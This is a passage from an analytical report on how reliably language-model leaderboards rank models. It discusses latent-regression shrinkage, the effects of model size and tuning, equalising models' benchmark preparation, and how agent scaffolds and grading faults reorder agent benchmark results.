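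The reliability estimate of 0.85 from the variance shares gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. A composite with that reliability should correlate at √0.85 = 0.92 with the part of performance that is consistent across benchmarks. The estimate is imprecise, and its plausible range of 0.61 to 0.94 implies correlations from 0.78 to 0.97. Changing the target could therefore account for much or all of the drop to 0.87. It would not explain why the disagreement is so concentrated at the top, unless the leading models' scores depended unusually heavily on benchmark-specific skills.

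Some of the turnover may also come from uncertainty in the new ranking. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) used 858 items to estimate three latent abilities for 5,055 models from the leaderboard's first version. It also calculated a rank interval for each model, the range of places consistent with the data. For the five highest-scoring models on each ability, every interval included first place, and many covered dozens or hundreds of places. Hardy and colleagues used far more items, so their ranking should be less noisy, but they do not report how uncertain the new top 1% is.

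### What an adjusted rank estimates

Latent regression combines two sources of information about a model: its answers and the ability we would expect from its size, tuning and contributor. The less precise the answers are, the more weight the expectation gets. If the answers alone give a standard error of SE, and models with the same characteristics have abilities that vary with a standard deviation of 1, then

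weight on the answers = 1 / (1 + SE²)

With a standard error of 0.5, which is realistic for a short test, the answers get a weight of 0.8 and the expectation gets 0.2. In the study's comparison of structures, bifactor estimates of general ability from one small set of items had a median reliability of 0.85, which implies shrinkage of about 15% even without the regression.

Suppose Model A has 7 billion parameters and Model B has 70 billion, with the same kind of tuning. Their answers alone suggest general abilities of 2.0 for A and 1.9 for B. Set the expected ability for A's size at 0. Using the published size effect, the expected ability for B's size is 1.05. The combined estimates are:

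- A: 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.60
- B: 0.8 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 1.05 = 1.73

B moves ahead of A even though A's answers were better. This can be sensible when we have little evidence, such as only 30 answers from each model. Larger models are usually more capable, so ranking the larger one higher may be right more often. But someone who wants to know which model did better on the test, or a contributor who has trained an unusually good small model, would have reason to object.

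With more answers, the expectation should matter less. If a model answered all 20,743 items and each was as informative as those in the example, the answers would get more than 99.9% of the weight. The resampling procedure doesn't benefit from this because each of the 500 fits uses only a few items and pulls the estimate toward the expectation by about the same amount. Averaging the estimates doesn't remove this pull, so the adjusted ranking depends more on size and tuning than it would if the researchers had been able to fit all the items together.

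The pull also affects how to read the study's plots, which show a stronger relationship between size and general ability in the adjusted estimates than in those from the bifactor model alone. Hardy and colleagues attribute the difference to removing ecosystem noise. Part of it comes from correcting the shrinkage described earlier, which is the purpose of latent regression. But the adjusted estimates also track size more closely because size is an input to them. They are therefore useful for measuring the average effect of size, but less suitable for judging an individual model.

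Comparing each model with others of the same size would give a third ranking, based on how far a model is above the level expected for its size. A reader might take "controlling for size" to mean this, but it is not the sense used here. In the example, A would lead by 2.0 to 0.85 because it does as well as a much larger model. This ranking would suit someone looking for good training methods, but someone choosing the most capable model would want the size advantage left in.

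Federiakin explains that before test developers can claim one person has less scientific literacy than another, they must show that the scores reflect scientific literacy as they define it, and that the difference is systematic rather than due to chance or to irrelevant characteristics of the people. Whether a characteristic is irrelevant depends on the claim. A model's size distorts a comparison of training recipes, but not a comparison of ability, since size is one of the reasons for a model's ability.

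Researchers can also adjust the models themselves instead of adjusting their scores statistically. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned models before testing them. This made the rankings on different benchmarks agree much more closely, and a single factor then accounted for nearly all of the differences in scores. They describe the result as a measure of what models can achieve after adaptation, and say that direct testing is still useful for judging how models perform as released. A user who plans to fine-tune a model may therefore want a different ranking from one who plans to use it unchanged.

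### Where the contributor effect goes

The published equation includes the contributor effect in a model's ability. If a contributor's models usually do better than their size and tuning suggest, each model's expected ability rises, and so does its estimate.

The code printed in the study instead models contributors as random effects on the items. *Mixed effects modeling for MIRT models* (Chalmers, 2024), the software's documentation, lists separate options for random effects on ability and on items. The item option adds the contributor's advantage directly to the chance of answering each item correctly and leaves it out of the ability. In effect, the items become easier for that contributor's models, so the same answers imply a lower ability.

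To see the difference, suppose that Model B comes from a contributor with a usual advantage of 0.3, and A comes from an average one. For simplicity, assume that the items have a discrimination of 1:

| Treatment of the contributor | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Calculation for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contributor effect | 1.60 | 1.73 | 0.8 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 1.05 |
| Part of ability, as in the equation | 1.60 | 1.79 | 0.8 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 1.35 |
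| Outside ability, as in the printed code | 1.60 | 1.49 | 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 1.05 |

The same fact about B's contributor raises B's estimate under the equation but lowers it under the code, by enough to put A ahead. If the researchers used the code's treatment, the adjusted ranking would penalise models from successful contributors. Such models are probably common at the top of the leaderboard, so the penalty might explain some of the turnover there.

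However, the printed code may differ from the code used in the study. It also defines the general factor using only the first benchmark's items, which contradicts the study's equation and is probably a mistake in the listing. Removing the contributors' 3.0% of the variance in latent ability should also have only a modest effect on the ranking as a whole, because it would leave a correlation of about 0.985 with the original abilities. It could easily swap close neighbours, but it could not lower the overall correlation to 0.86.

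### A standard error that depends on computing time

Hardy and colleagues also give a standard error for the combined ability estimates. If the 500 weights add up to W, it is

SE = 1 / √W

This formula is correct for independent studies that each collect new data. Here, every fit reuses answers from the same set. Suppose each one gives a model a standard error of 0.45. The formula then depends on how often the researchers repeat the procedure:

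| Number of item draws | Standard error from the formula |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.020 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

With enough computing time, we could make the standard error as small as we liked without asking any model another question.

The draws are independent given the data, which is how the study justifies the formula. But once the answers are fixed, extra draws only make the estimate of the average over all possible draws more precise. They provide no information about how the model would do on new items.

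The result is more misleading the more often the same items are reused. With five items from each benchmark, 500 draws use 15,000 item slots, fewer than the 20,743 items available. Considering only the luck of the item draw, the formula may not be far off for general ability at that point. After about 690 draws, the slots outnumber the items. Short benchmarks run out much sooner. IFEval has only 531 items, so 500 draws would use each one almost five times on average, and the formula would treat each use as new evidence.

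The formula also ignores errors that all the draws share. In the earlier example, Model A's estimate is 1.60 after the pull toward its expected level. If the formula gives a standard error of 0.02, the 95% interval runs from 1.56 to 1.64. If A's true ability is 2.0, as its answers suggested, the interval misses it, and more draws would only narrow the interval around the same wrong value. The standard error is therefore unsuitable for calculating the intervals a leaderboard publishes. The study reports its ranks without intervals, so it does not use the standard error this way for them.

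### How far the result extends

Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that their data are one snapshot of one leaderboard with six benchmarks, and that leaderboards change over time. They say the quality of the metadata is unknown, and they treat the contributor and deployment labels as noisy stand-ins for what contributors did.

Poor labels affect the adjusted ranking more than the original, because a plain average ignores them, while in a latent regression they help determine each model's expected ability. In the example above, recording A's size as 70 billion parameters instead of 7 billion would have raised its estimate from 1.60 to 1.81 and moved it ahead of B, with no change in any model's answers. Six submissions had no valid size, so the researchers left them out of this part of the analysis.

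The warning against causal readings applies to size as well as contributors. The size effect of 1.05 describes how larger and smaller models in this pool differ on average, after adjusting for the recorded tuning and contributor. Larger models may also have had better data or more careful training, so the figure does not predict what would happen if someone made a particular model ten times larger. Likewise, 42 leaders left the top 1%, but this doesn't show that their contributors gained those places unfairly or that the models now there would serve users better.

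## Which factors push models up or down?

The latent regression adjusts the ranking and also estimates how each ability varies with a model's size and tuning. Hardy and colleagues found that larger models have clearly higher general ability, while models tested with a chat template are mainly better at following instructions. These findings are only associations, but other researchers have run experiments in which they gave every model the same training before the test.

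### The coefficients

The table shows the estimated difference in each ability, with a reliability in brackets. It leaves out the BBH-specific factor, where no coefficient was larger than 0.17 in either direction.

| | General | IFEval | MATH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters | 1.05 (0.97) | −0.08 (0.39) | 0.13 (0.18) | 0.52 (0.57) | 0.07 (0.20) | 0.04 (0.07) |
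| Chat template | −0.22 (0.86) | 1.82 (0.99) | 0.29 (0.86) | 0.08 (0.19) | −0.66 (0.44) | −1.03 (0.47) |
| Mixture of experts | −0.84 (0.97) | 0.01 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | −0.29 (0.35) | 0.11 (0.19) | −0.08 (0.27) |
| Chat model | −1.05 (0.64) | −0.84 (0.72) | −0.92 (0.79) | −0.31 (0.14) | 0.42 (0.37) | 0.52 (0.36) |
| Domain-specific tuning | −1.16 (0.98) | −0.80 (0.95) | −0.43 (0.86) | −0.46 (0.56) | 0.20 (0.31) | 0.39 (0.45) |
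| Merge | −0.65 (0.89) | −0.79 (0.95) | −0.58 (0.80) | −0.64 (0.65) | 0.24 (0.35) | 0.41 (0.31) |
| Pretrained only | −1.19 (0.76) | −0.86 (0.91) | −0.61 (0.87) | −0.40 (0.35) | 0.14 (0.21) | 0.70 (0.80) |
| Continued pretraining | −1.51 (0.99) | −1.05 (0.86) | −0.74 (0.79) | −0.34 (0.26) | 0.06 (0.07) | 0.72 (0.77) |

A chat template is the fixed layout of markers that separates a user's words from a model's replies. A mixture of experts is a model that uses only some of its parameters for each word.

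The reliability compares a coefficient β with how much it varies between random draws of items, which has variance τ²:

reliability = β² / (β² + τ²)

We can solve this for τ, which is easier to interpret. For the effect of size on general ability, τ is about 0.19, so the estimate stays close to 1.05 whichever items the researchers draw. For the effect of a chat template on MuSR, τ is about 1.09, slightly larger than the coefficient, so if the estimates follow a bell curve, about one draw in six would reverse the coefficient's sign.

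### What size changes

If a small model has a 50% chance of solving an MMLU-Pro item with a loading of 1 on both its factors, a model ten times larger has an 83% chance, because the coefficients for general ability and MMLU-Pro add up to 1.57. For a GPQA item with the same loadings and the same 50% starting point, the larger model has a 75% chance.

So the near-zero coefficient for GPQA means that larger models improve on it about as much as their general ability predicts, not that they don't improve. On MMLU-Pro they improve more than that, perhaps because larger models can store more facts. Hardy and colleagues also write that size has diminishing returns for complex reasoning, but the regression can't show this because it fits a straight line to the logarithm of size, which assumes that every doubling of size has the same effect.

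Their discussion also reports a small negative relationship between size and the MuSR-specific factor, but the coefficient in their results is +0.04, with a reliability of 0.07. There is therefore no good evidence for an effect in either direction.

For mixtures of experts, the general coefficient of −0.84 is equivalent to a reduction in size by a factor of 10^(0.84/1.05), or about 6.3. With the same parameter count and tuning, a mixture of experts performs like an ordinary model about a sixth as large. This makes sense if the recorded size counts all the parameters, including those not used for a given word.

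### Merges and tuning: compared with what?

All five kinds of model in the lower part of the table have negative coefficients for general ability. Each coefficient compares one kind with a reference category, so the negative signs can't mean that every kind is below average. The study doesn't specify the reference category, but it must be a leftover group, such as entries with an unusual label or none, because pretrained, chat, merged and tuned models all have their own coefficients.

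Fortunately, the reference cancels out when we subtract one coefficient from another. Taking pretrained-only models as the baseline gives a more useful table:

| Difference from a pretrained-only model | General | IFEval | MATH | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | +0.54 | +0.07 | +0.03 | −0.29 |
| Domain-specific tuning | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.18 | −0.31 |
| Continued pretraining | −0.32 | −0.19 | −0.13 | +0.02 |
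| Chat model without a template | +0.14 | +0.02 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| Chat model with a template | −0.08 | +1.84 | −0.02 | −1.21 |

Domain-specific tuning looked very harmful (−1.16) when compared with the unknown reference group, but compared with pretrained models, it makes almost no difference to general ability (0.03). The reliability of 0.98 applies only to the first comparison.

Merges have the largest advantage, 0.54, which is what we would expect from a pretrained model about 3.3 times as large. But people probably merge models that already score well, so part of the advantage may come from that choice and not from merging. A fairer test would compare each merge with the best model that went into it.

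### Gaining on the composite while losing general ability

A chat template goes with a large gain on IFEval and a small loss of general ability. Whether that raises the composite depends on the other benchmarks. Suppose a model without a template gets 50% on all six, every item has a loading of 1 on both its factors, and the composite is the plain average of the percentages. The middle column below applies the general coefficient and only the two specific ones with a reliability above 0.8, while the last column applies all of them:

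| Benchmark | General, IFEval and MATH coefficients | All coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | 83% |
| MATH | 52% | 52% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45% | 47% |
| BBH | 45% | 44% |
| GPQA | 45% | 29% |
| MuSR | 45% | 22% |
| Composite | 52.2% | 46.1% |

In the middle column, general ability falls by 0.22 and four of the six scores get worse, but the composite rises by 2.2 points because the gain on IFEval outweighs the losses. With all the coefficients included, the composite falls by 3.9 points. Whether it rises or falls therefore depends mainly on two of the less reliable coefficients, those for GPQA and MuSR. It also depends on the real loadings, which are probably weaker than 1 for some of these specific factors.

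Hardy and colleagues suggest that the drop on MuSR may reflect a cognitive trade-off, in which training models to follow instructions slightly impairs their flexible reasoning. A simpler explanation is the answer format. The template is associated with gains on the two benchmarks where models write out an answer, and with losses or almost no change on the other four, which are mostly multiple-choice. The template's extra markers around a multiple-choice question might disrupt how a model picks an option without affecting its reasoning.

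### Why one slope has a reliability of 0.53 and the other 0.97

Hardy and colleagues also estimated the effect of size directly from benchmark scores, without latent abilities. They let the effect vary across benchmarks, contributors, architectures, kinds of deployment and their combinations. Their published variances imply that scores rise by about 11 points on average for each tenfold increase in size, but that this slope typically varies by about 10 points from one context to another. The reliability is

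10.9² / (10.9² + 10.3²) = 0.53

If the slopes follow a bell curve, larger models would score lower than smaller ones in about one context in seven, so a single scaling law for all benchmark scores would be misleading.

This 0.53 and the 0.97 for general ability measure stability against different things, so the abstract's comparison of them does not show that latent estimates nearly double the reliability of the scaling law. The 0.53 measures how much the slope varies between contexts such as benchmarks and contributors. The study describes the 0.97 as stability across contributors, but the appendix calculates it from the variation between random draws of items, always with the same models. The printed regression also has no term that would let the effect of size differ between contributors. According to a footnote, the two indices are "not directly exchangeable".

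Part of the gap reflects an advantage of the latent approach. Differences between benchmarks, including their interactions with other factors, account for about 53% of the variation in the score-based slope. The latent regression moves these differences into the benchmark-specific factors. Removing them from the score-based calculation raises its reliability from 0.53 to about 0.70. The remaining variation comes from contributors, architectures and deployments, and the 0.97 figure doesn't measure it.

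Both findings can be true because general ability rises with size by a similar amount whichever items we use, while the benefit of size differs greatly between contributors and model families. To compare the approaches fairly, the researchers would need to fit the latent regression with a separate size effect for each contributor. The appendix gives an equation for this.

### The base model as a common cause

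Even a stable coefficient can be misleading if the models differ in something the regression leaves out. The base model is an obvious candidate, because it affects every benchmark score of the models built from it.

For example, suppose base model P scores 40 on instruction-following and 20 on mathematics, while Q scores 60 and 50. Fine-tuning either one adds 10 points to instruction-following and takes 5 points from mathematics, so the tuned P scores 50 and 15, and the tuned Q scores 70 and 45. Across all four models, those better at following instructions tend to be better at mathematics, even though tuning lowered the mathematics scores. The base model is a confounder, a common cause of both scores that creates a misleading association between them.

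Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, tried to remove this confounding statistically. They treat benchmark scores as weighted sums of a few latent capabilities, then look for causal relations between those capabilities while controlling for the base model. They report a causal chain from general problem-solving to instruction-following to mathematical reasoning. If that is right, training that improves instruction-following should also improve mathematical reasoning. The bifactor model can't represent such a chain because it assumes that the specific abilities are uncorrelated.

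Nobody changed one capability to test whether the next one in the chain would change too, so the direction of the arrows depends on the method's assumptions. The final step may also partly reflect how a benchmark marks answers. When a mathematics test requires a fixed closing sentence, as the leaderboard's did before the company replaced its marking program, a model that follows instructions better scores higher without being better at mathematics.

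Hardy and colleagues' main regression has no term for the base family, so its coefficients for tuning may partly reflect which base models people chose to tune. Comparing a tuned model with its own base avoids this problem. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored about 15 points lower on GPQA than its base version. This is consistent with the negative GPQA coefficient for chat templates, but one pair of models is weak evidence.

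### Giving every model the same preparation

Models also differ in how well their training prepared them for the kind of task in a benchmark. A developer might, for instance, include many multiple-choice questions in the training data, or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". It doesn't involve leaked test questions.

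Researchers tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. Models trained after November 2023 did much better than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. The gap almost disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K.

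To test whether task preparation could produce such a gap, they fine-tuned copies of older models that had used at least as much computing power as the smallest newer model. The copies then outperformed the originals by a margin similar to that of the newer models. Fine-tuning both the copies and the originals further removed this advantage.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Gap before equal preparation | Gap after |
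|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with and without task training | MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Older models with and without task training | GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |

The format of the questions had a similar effect. ARC and HellaSwag usually test which answer a model rates as the most likely continuation of the text, and newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points respectively. When the researchers switched MMLU to the continuation format, the newer models' lead almost vanished. Both formats required the same knowledge, so newer models seem to have been better mainly at answering multiple-choice questions.

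The adjustment also changed comparisons between model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed similar trends as computing power increased. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same problem on five of the leaderboard's six later benchmarks, all except IFEval, and in another 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

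Fine-tuning removed the newer models' advantage, but models with more pretraining still did better afterwards. This suggests that fine-tuning did not equalise models by erasing real differences in ability. The trend also became cleaner. Computing power and the split between older and newer models together explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94%.

Zhang et al. extended the approach, which they call train-before-test, to 24 benchmarks and 61 models from six families, none larger than 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on validation questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. The rankings on different benchmarks then agreed much better:

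| | Direct testing | Train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Share of model pairs that two benchmarks order differently | 24% | 12% |
| Kendall's τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variance explained by the largest component | 70% | 86% |
| The same for Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

The shares of model pairs follow from τ, ignoring ties. About half of the disagreement between benchmarks disappeared once every model had the same preparation, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Some of what a bifactor model would count as benchmark-specific ability may therefore be differences in preparation.

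To check that fine-tuning hadn't created an artificial agreement, Zhang et al. also measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. Base models' ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with their benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models the average was only 0.51, which the researchers attribute to instruction tuning making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

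The choice of benchmarks may have made the result look somewhat better. The researchers left out six because of fine-tuning problems, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. The remaining 24 were mostly multiple-choice tests, so it is unclear how far the result extends to long tasks that use tools.

Many newer benchmarks have no training data, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) addresses the lack of data by using reinforcement learning at test time instead of a training set. This method also brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, much closer together.

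Equal preparation could also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats developers as players in a game who tune their models to rank higher. It proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test creates exactly one equilibrium, in which models are ranked by latent quality.

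### Associations and interventions

Only the experiments on task preparation changed a factor and measured what happened to the same models:

| Factor | Evidence | What would test it further |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Association in the leaderboard data | Training models of several sizes on the same data |
| Chat template | Association | Running the same model with and without the template |
| Merging and domain-specific tuning | Association | Comparing each model with the ones it came from |
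| Base model | Association, with statistical control | Applying the same tuning to different base models |
| Task preparation | Intervention | Repeating the experiments on larger models and agent tasks |

The intervention shows that task preparation can produce a gap as large as the one between older and newer models. It doesn't prove that preparation caused the original gap, because nobody retrained the newer models without it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out the assumptions needed to conclude that it did.

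Researchers have long studied scaling in controlled training runs, which provide independent evidence that larger models tend to perform better, but the figure of 1.05 is specific to this pool. The effect of the chat template would be the easiest to test because doing so requires no training.

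## Does the rank belong to the model or to the software around it?

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a model read a question and wrote an answer. Many newer benchmarks test agents on tasks that take many steps, such as repairing a program or rebooking a flight. A language model only produces text, so it needs software called a scaffold, or harness, to turn that text into commands, run them and return the results. The scaffold also provides the model's tools and determines how much of the history the model receives and when an attempt ends.

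An agent's score therefore belongs to the combination of model and scaffold, even when a leaderboard lists it under the model's name. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool.

Whether this is a problem depends on what we want to rank. A company buying a finished coding agent cares about how the model and scaffold perform together, since it is paying for both. A company that needs a model for its own scaffold cares about the model, so an advantage that a model has only in someone else's scaffold is measurement error.

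### From first place to last

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a team at Princeton University, tests many models in more than one scaffold. Its benchmark CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks, in which an agent has to reproduce results from a scientific paper using the paper's code. HAL's pages *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code*, named after two scaffolds, list scores for the same four models:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in tasks solved |
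|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | +11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9% | 46.7% | +8 |

Opus 4.1 goes from first to last. Each pair ran only once, so luck could explain its loss of four tasks, but Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks is far too large to be luck. Opus 4.5 had failed more than half of the tasks in the old scaffold. HAL's page *CORE-Bench Hard* reports that checking the marking by hand raised its score in the new scaffold further, to 95.5%, and that the team then declared the benchmark solved.

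### The reliability formula for models

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates how common such reversals are. Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 runs from HAL, covering 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. They counted a model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. They used generalizability theory, as with the open models earlier, to split the variance by source. Because each run either succeeds or fails, they worked in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure.

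For a single benchmark with t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t × s))

- **M** is the variance of the differences between models that persist across tasks and scaffolds.
- **MT** is the variance from models doing better or worse than expected on particular tasks. Adding tasks averages it out.
- **MS** is the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others. Only adding scaffolds averages it out.
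- **E** is everything left over, including the luck of a single run.

The formula omits task difficulty and the general quality of a scaffold because, like benchmark difficulty earlier, they cancel out when all models are tested under the same conditions.

To rank complete systems, meaning pairs of a model and a scaffold, we count MS and the general quality of the scaffold as signal. The error then consists only of terms that more tasks average out. The same data therefore give very different answers to the two questions:

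| Benchmark | Scaffolds | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
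| GAIA | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Systems score between 0.935 and 0.994, and models between 0.148 and 0.841. As with the open models, a high figure for the whole pool doesn't mean the figure is high among its leaders. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated a related measure of reliability for SWE-bench Verified and found it was 0.994 across all 134 submissions but only 0.475 across the top ten.

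Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds agree about the order of models when both use the same tasks. Agreement was lowest on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using live websites, at 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577), and highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947). Both intervals are wide. HAL lists only four models in Claude Code, so the CORE-Bench Hard estimate mostly reflects how well the other two scaffolds agree. This is why it can be high even though Opus 4.1 fell from first to last on that benchmark.

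### Why more tasks stop helping

GAIA, a test of general assistance such as finding and combining information from the web and from files, shows how the ceiling arises. It has 165 tasks. In the study's estimates, M is 4.2% of the total variance, MT is 10.2%, MS is 7.9% and E is 26.7%. Putting these into the formula gives:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 1 | 4.2 / (4.2 + 0.06 + 7.9 + 0.16) | 0.34 |
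| 1,650 | 1 | 4.2 / (4.2 + 0.01 + 7.9 + 0.02) | 0.35 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 4.2 / (4.2 + 7.9) | 0.35 |
| 165 | 2 | 4.2 / (4.2 + 0.06 + 3.95 + 0.08) | 0.51 |
| 82 | 2 | 4.2 / (4.2 + 0.12 + 3.95 + 0.16) | 0.50 |

With one scaffold, the 165 tasks already reduce task-related error to almost nothing. Nearly all the remaining error is the 7.9 from the match between model and scaffold, and adding tasks doesn't reduce it. Running half as many tasks in each of two scaffolds takes about the same number of runs and raises reliability from 0.34 to 0.50.

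On each of the nine benchmarks, unlimited further tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097. The published figures for models fit the formula only with s = 1, so they describe a ranking from a single scaffold. Averaging each model's results over both of GAIA's scaffolds would make the ranking considerably more reliable than the published 0.318.

These estimates rest on only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. On USACO, a set of programming olympiad problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds. The data there contain little information about how much the match between model and scaffold matters, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model's starting assumptions. HAL also usually compares a general-purpose scaffold with one built for the benchmark, so the differences may be larger than a user would see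 when choosing between two general products.

### Comparing a scaffold change with a rerun

Part of what looks like a scaffold effect may be ordinary variation between runs. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate on 15 customer-service tasks by up to 27 points. But when the researchers reran another model without changing its scaffold, its success rate moved by 13 points.

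*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares the effect of changing the scaffold with the variation between repeated runs. Liu and Han ran seven models in three coding scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent) on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of the runs. No scaffold was consistently best. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning a model in the same scaffold.

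The four models tested on a larger set of 445 easier tasks ranked in the same order in all three scaffolds. Their scores were far apart, ranging from about 70% to 95% in Claude Code. Models with closer scores can rank in a different order when the scaffold changes. On the hard tasks, HY4-Preview solved an average of 25 over two runs in mini-SWE-agent, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 20.5. In OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 27 and HY4-Preview averaged 22.5. Neither lead is conclusive, because there were only 45 hard tasks.

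Some pairings of model and scaffold had effects larger than rerun noise. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. The model's replies sometimes hit the length limit, and OpenCode did not let it continue. This problem is specific to the pairing, but it would distort any ranking of models that used only OpenCode.

Other comparisons also suggest that scaffolds rarely reverse large gaps but can reverse small ones:

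- Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in two scaffolds. The range of the average effects was 5.2 times as wide for models as for scaffolds. However, the models ranged from very small to leading ones, and an average scaffold effect doesn't reorder models anyway. Only the match between model and scaffold does.
- *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a new scaffold roughly preserves the order of models even when it changes their scores, because it is hard to build one that lifts a weak model past a much stronger one.
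- In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the evaluation organisation found that these two specialised tools did no better than its own default scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Claude Code's huge advantage on CORE-Bench Hard therefore says as much about the older scaffold there as about Claude Code.

The public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard shows bigger differences. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged over 29.8 points across nine scaffolds, whereas the top thirty entries spanned only 8.8 points. Two pairs of scaffolds switched order depending on the model. The scaffold may not have caused the whole range, because the submissions date from 2023 to 2025 and come from teams with different skills and budgets. Repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold at different dates differed by a median of 5.4 points.

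Scaffolds can differ much more in how much text they process than in how often they succeed. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found that three scaffolds running the same model differed by at most 8 points in pass rate, but by up to a factor of 40 in the amount of text processed per solved task.

### When the grader creates the difference

TAU-bench Airline tests whether an agent can handle requests from a simulated airline customer. The grading program runs only when a conversation formally ends. HAL's general-purpose scaffold often sent a closing message that did not formally end the conversation, so the software recorded a failure without checking the result. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that the program graded only 51% of this scaffold's attempts, compared with 98% for a scaffold built for the benchmark.

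On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the general scaffold had trailed by 13 points across nine models. Liu graded the missing attempts from the saved records, and the gap disappeared. Among 27 runs in the two scaffolds, the correction reversed the order of 48 of the 351 pairs of runs. Some of the newly credited attempts passed because the right action was to leave the database unchanged, but in 23 others the agent made a change that the task required.

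HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning, but left the archived scores unchanged. According to HAL's page *TAU-bench Airline*, the team withdrew results from the benchmark's third scaffold in December 2025 because the examples that scaffold showed to models included test tasks.

Hardy and colleagues used HAL's results, including those from the withdrawn scaffold, so some of what they count as a match between model and scaffold on this benchmark is probably faulty grading or leaked answers. This benchmark also has the largest gain from unlimited tasks, 0.097. The next largest is 0.055, so the conclusion that more tasks help little doesn't depend on this benchmark.

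### Nine benchmarks instead of one

Models also have strengths on particular benchmarks, which are another source of error when ranking models on agent tasks in general. Hardy and colleagues fitted all nine benchmarks together to separate these strengths from differences that hold across benchmarks. For the same total number of tasks, they project a reliability of about 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with nine.

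We can nearly reproduce this from their variance shares. Consistent differences between models make up 3.2% of the variance. The error that more tasks can't remove has three parts: 1.5% from models suiting particular benchmarks, 0.8% from models suiting particular scaffolds, and 1.6% from combinations of all three. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks:

- One benchmark: 3.2 / (3.2 + 1.5 + 0.8 + 1.6) = 0.45
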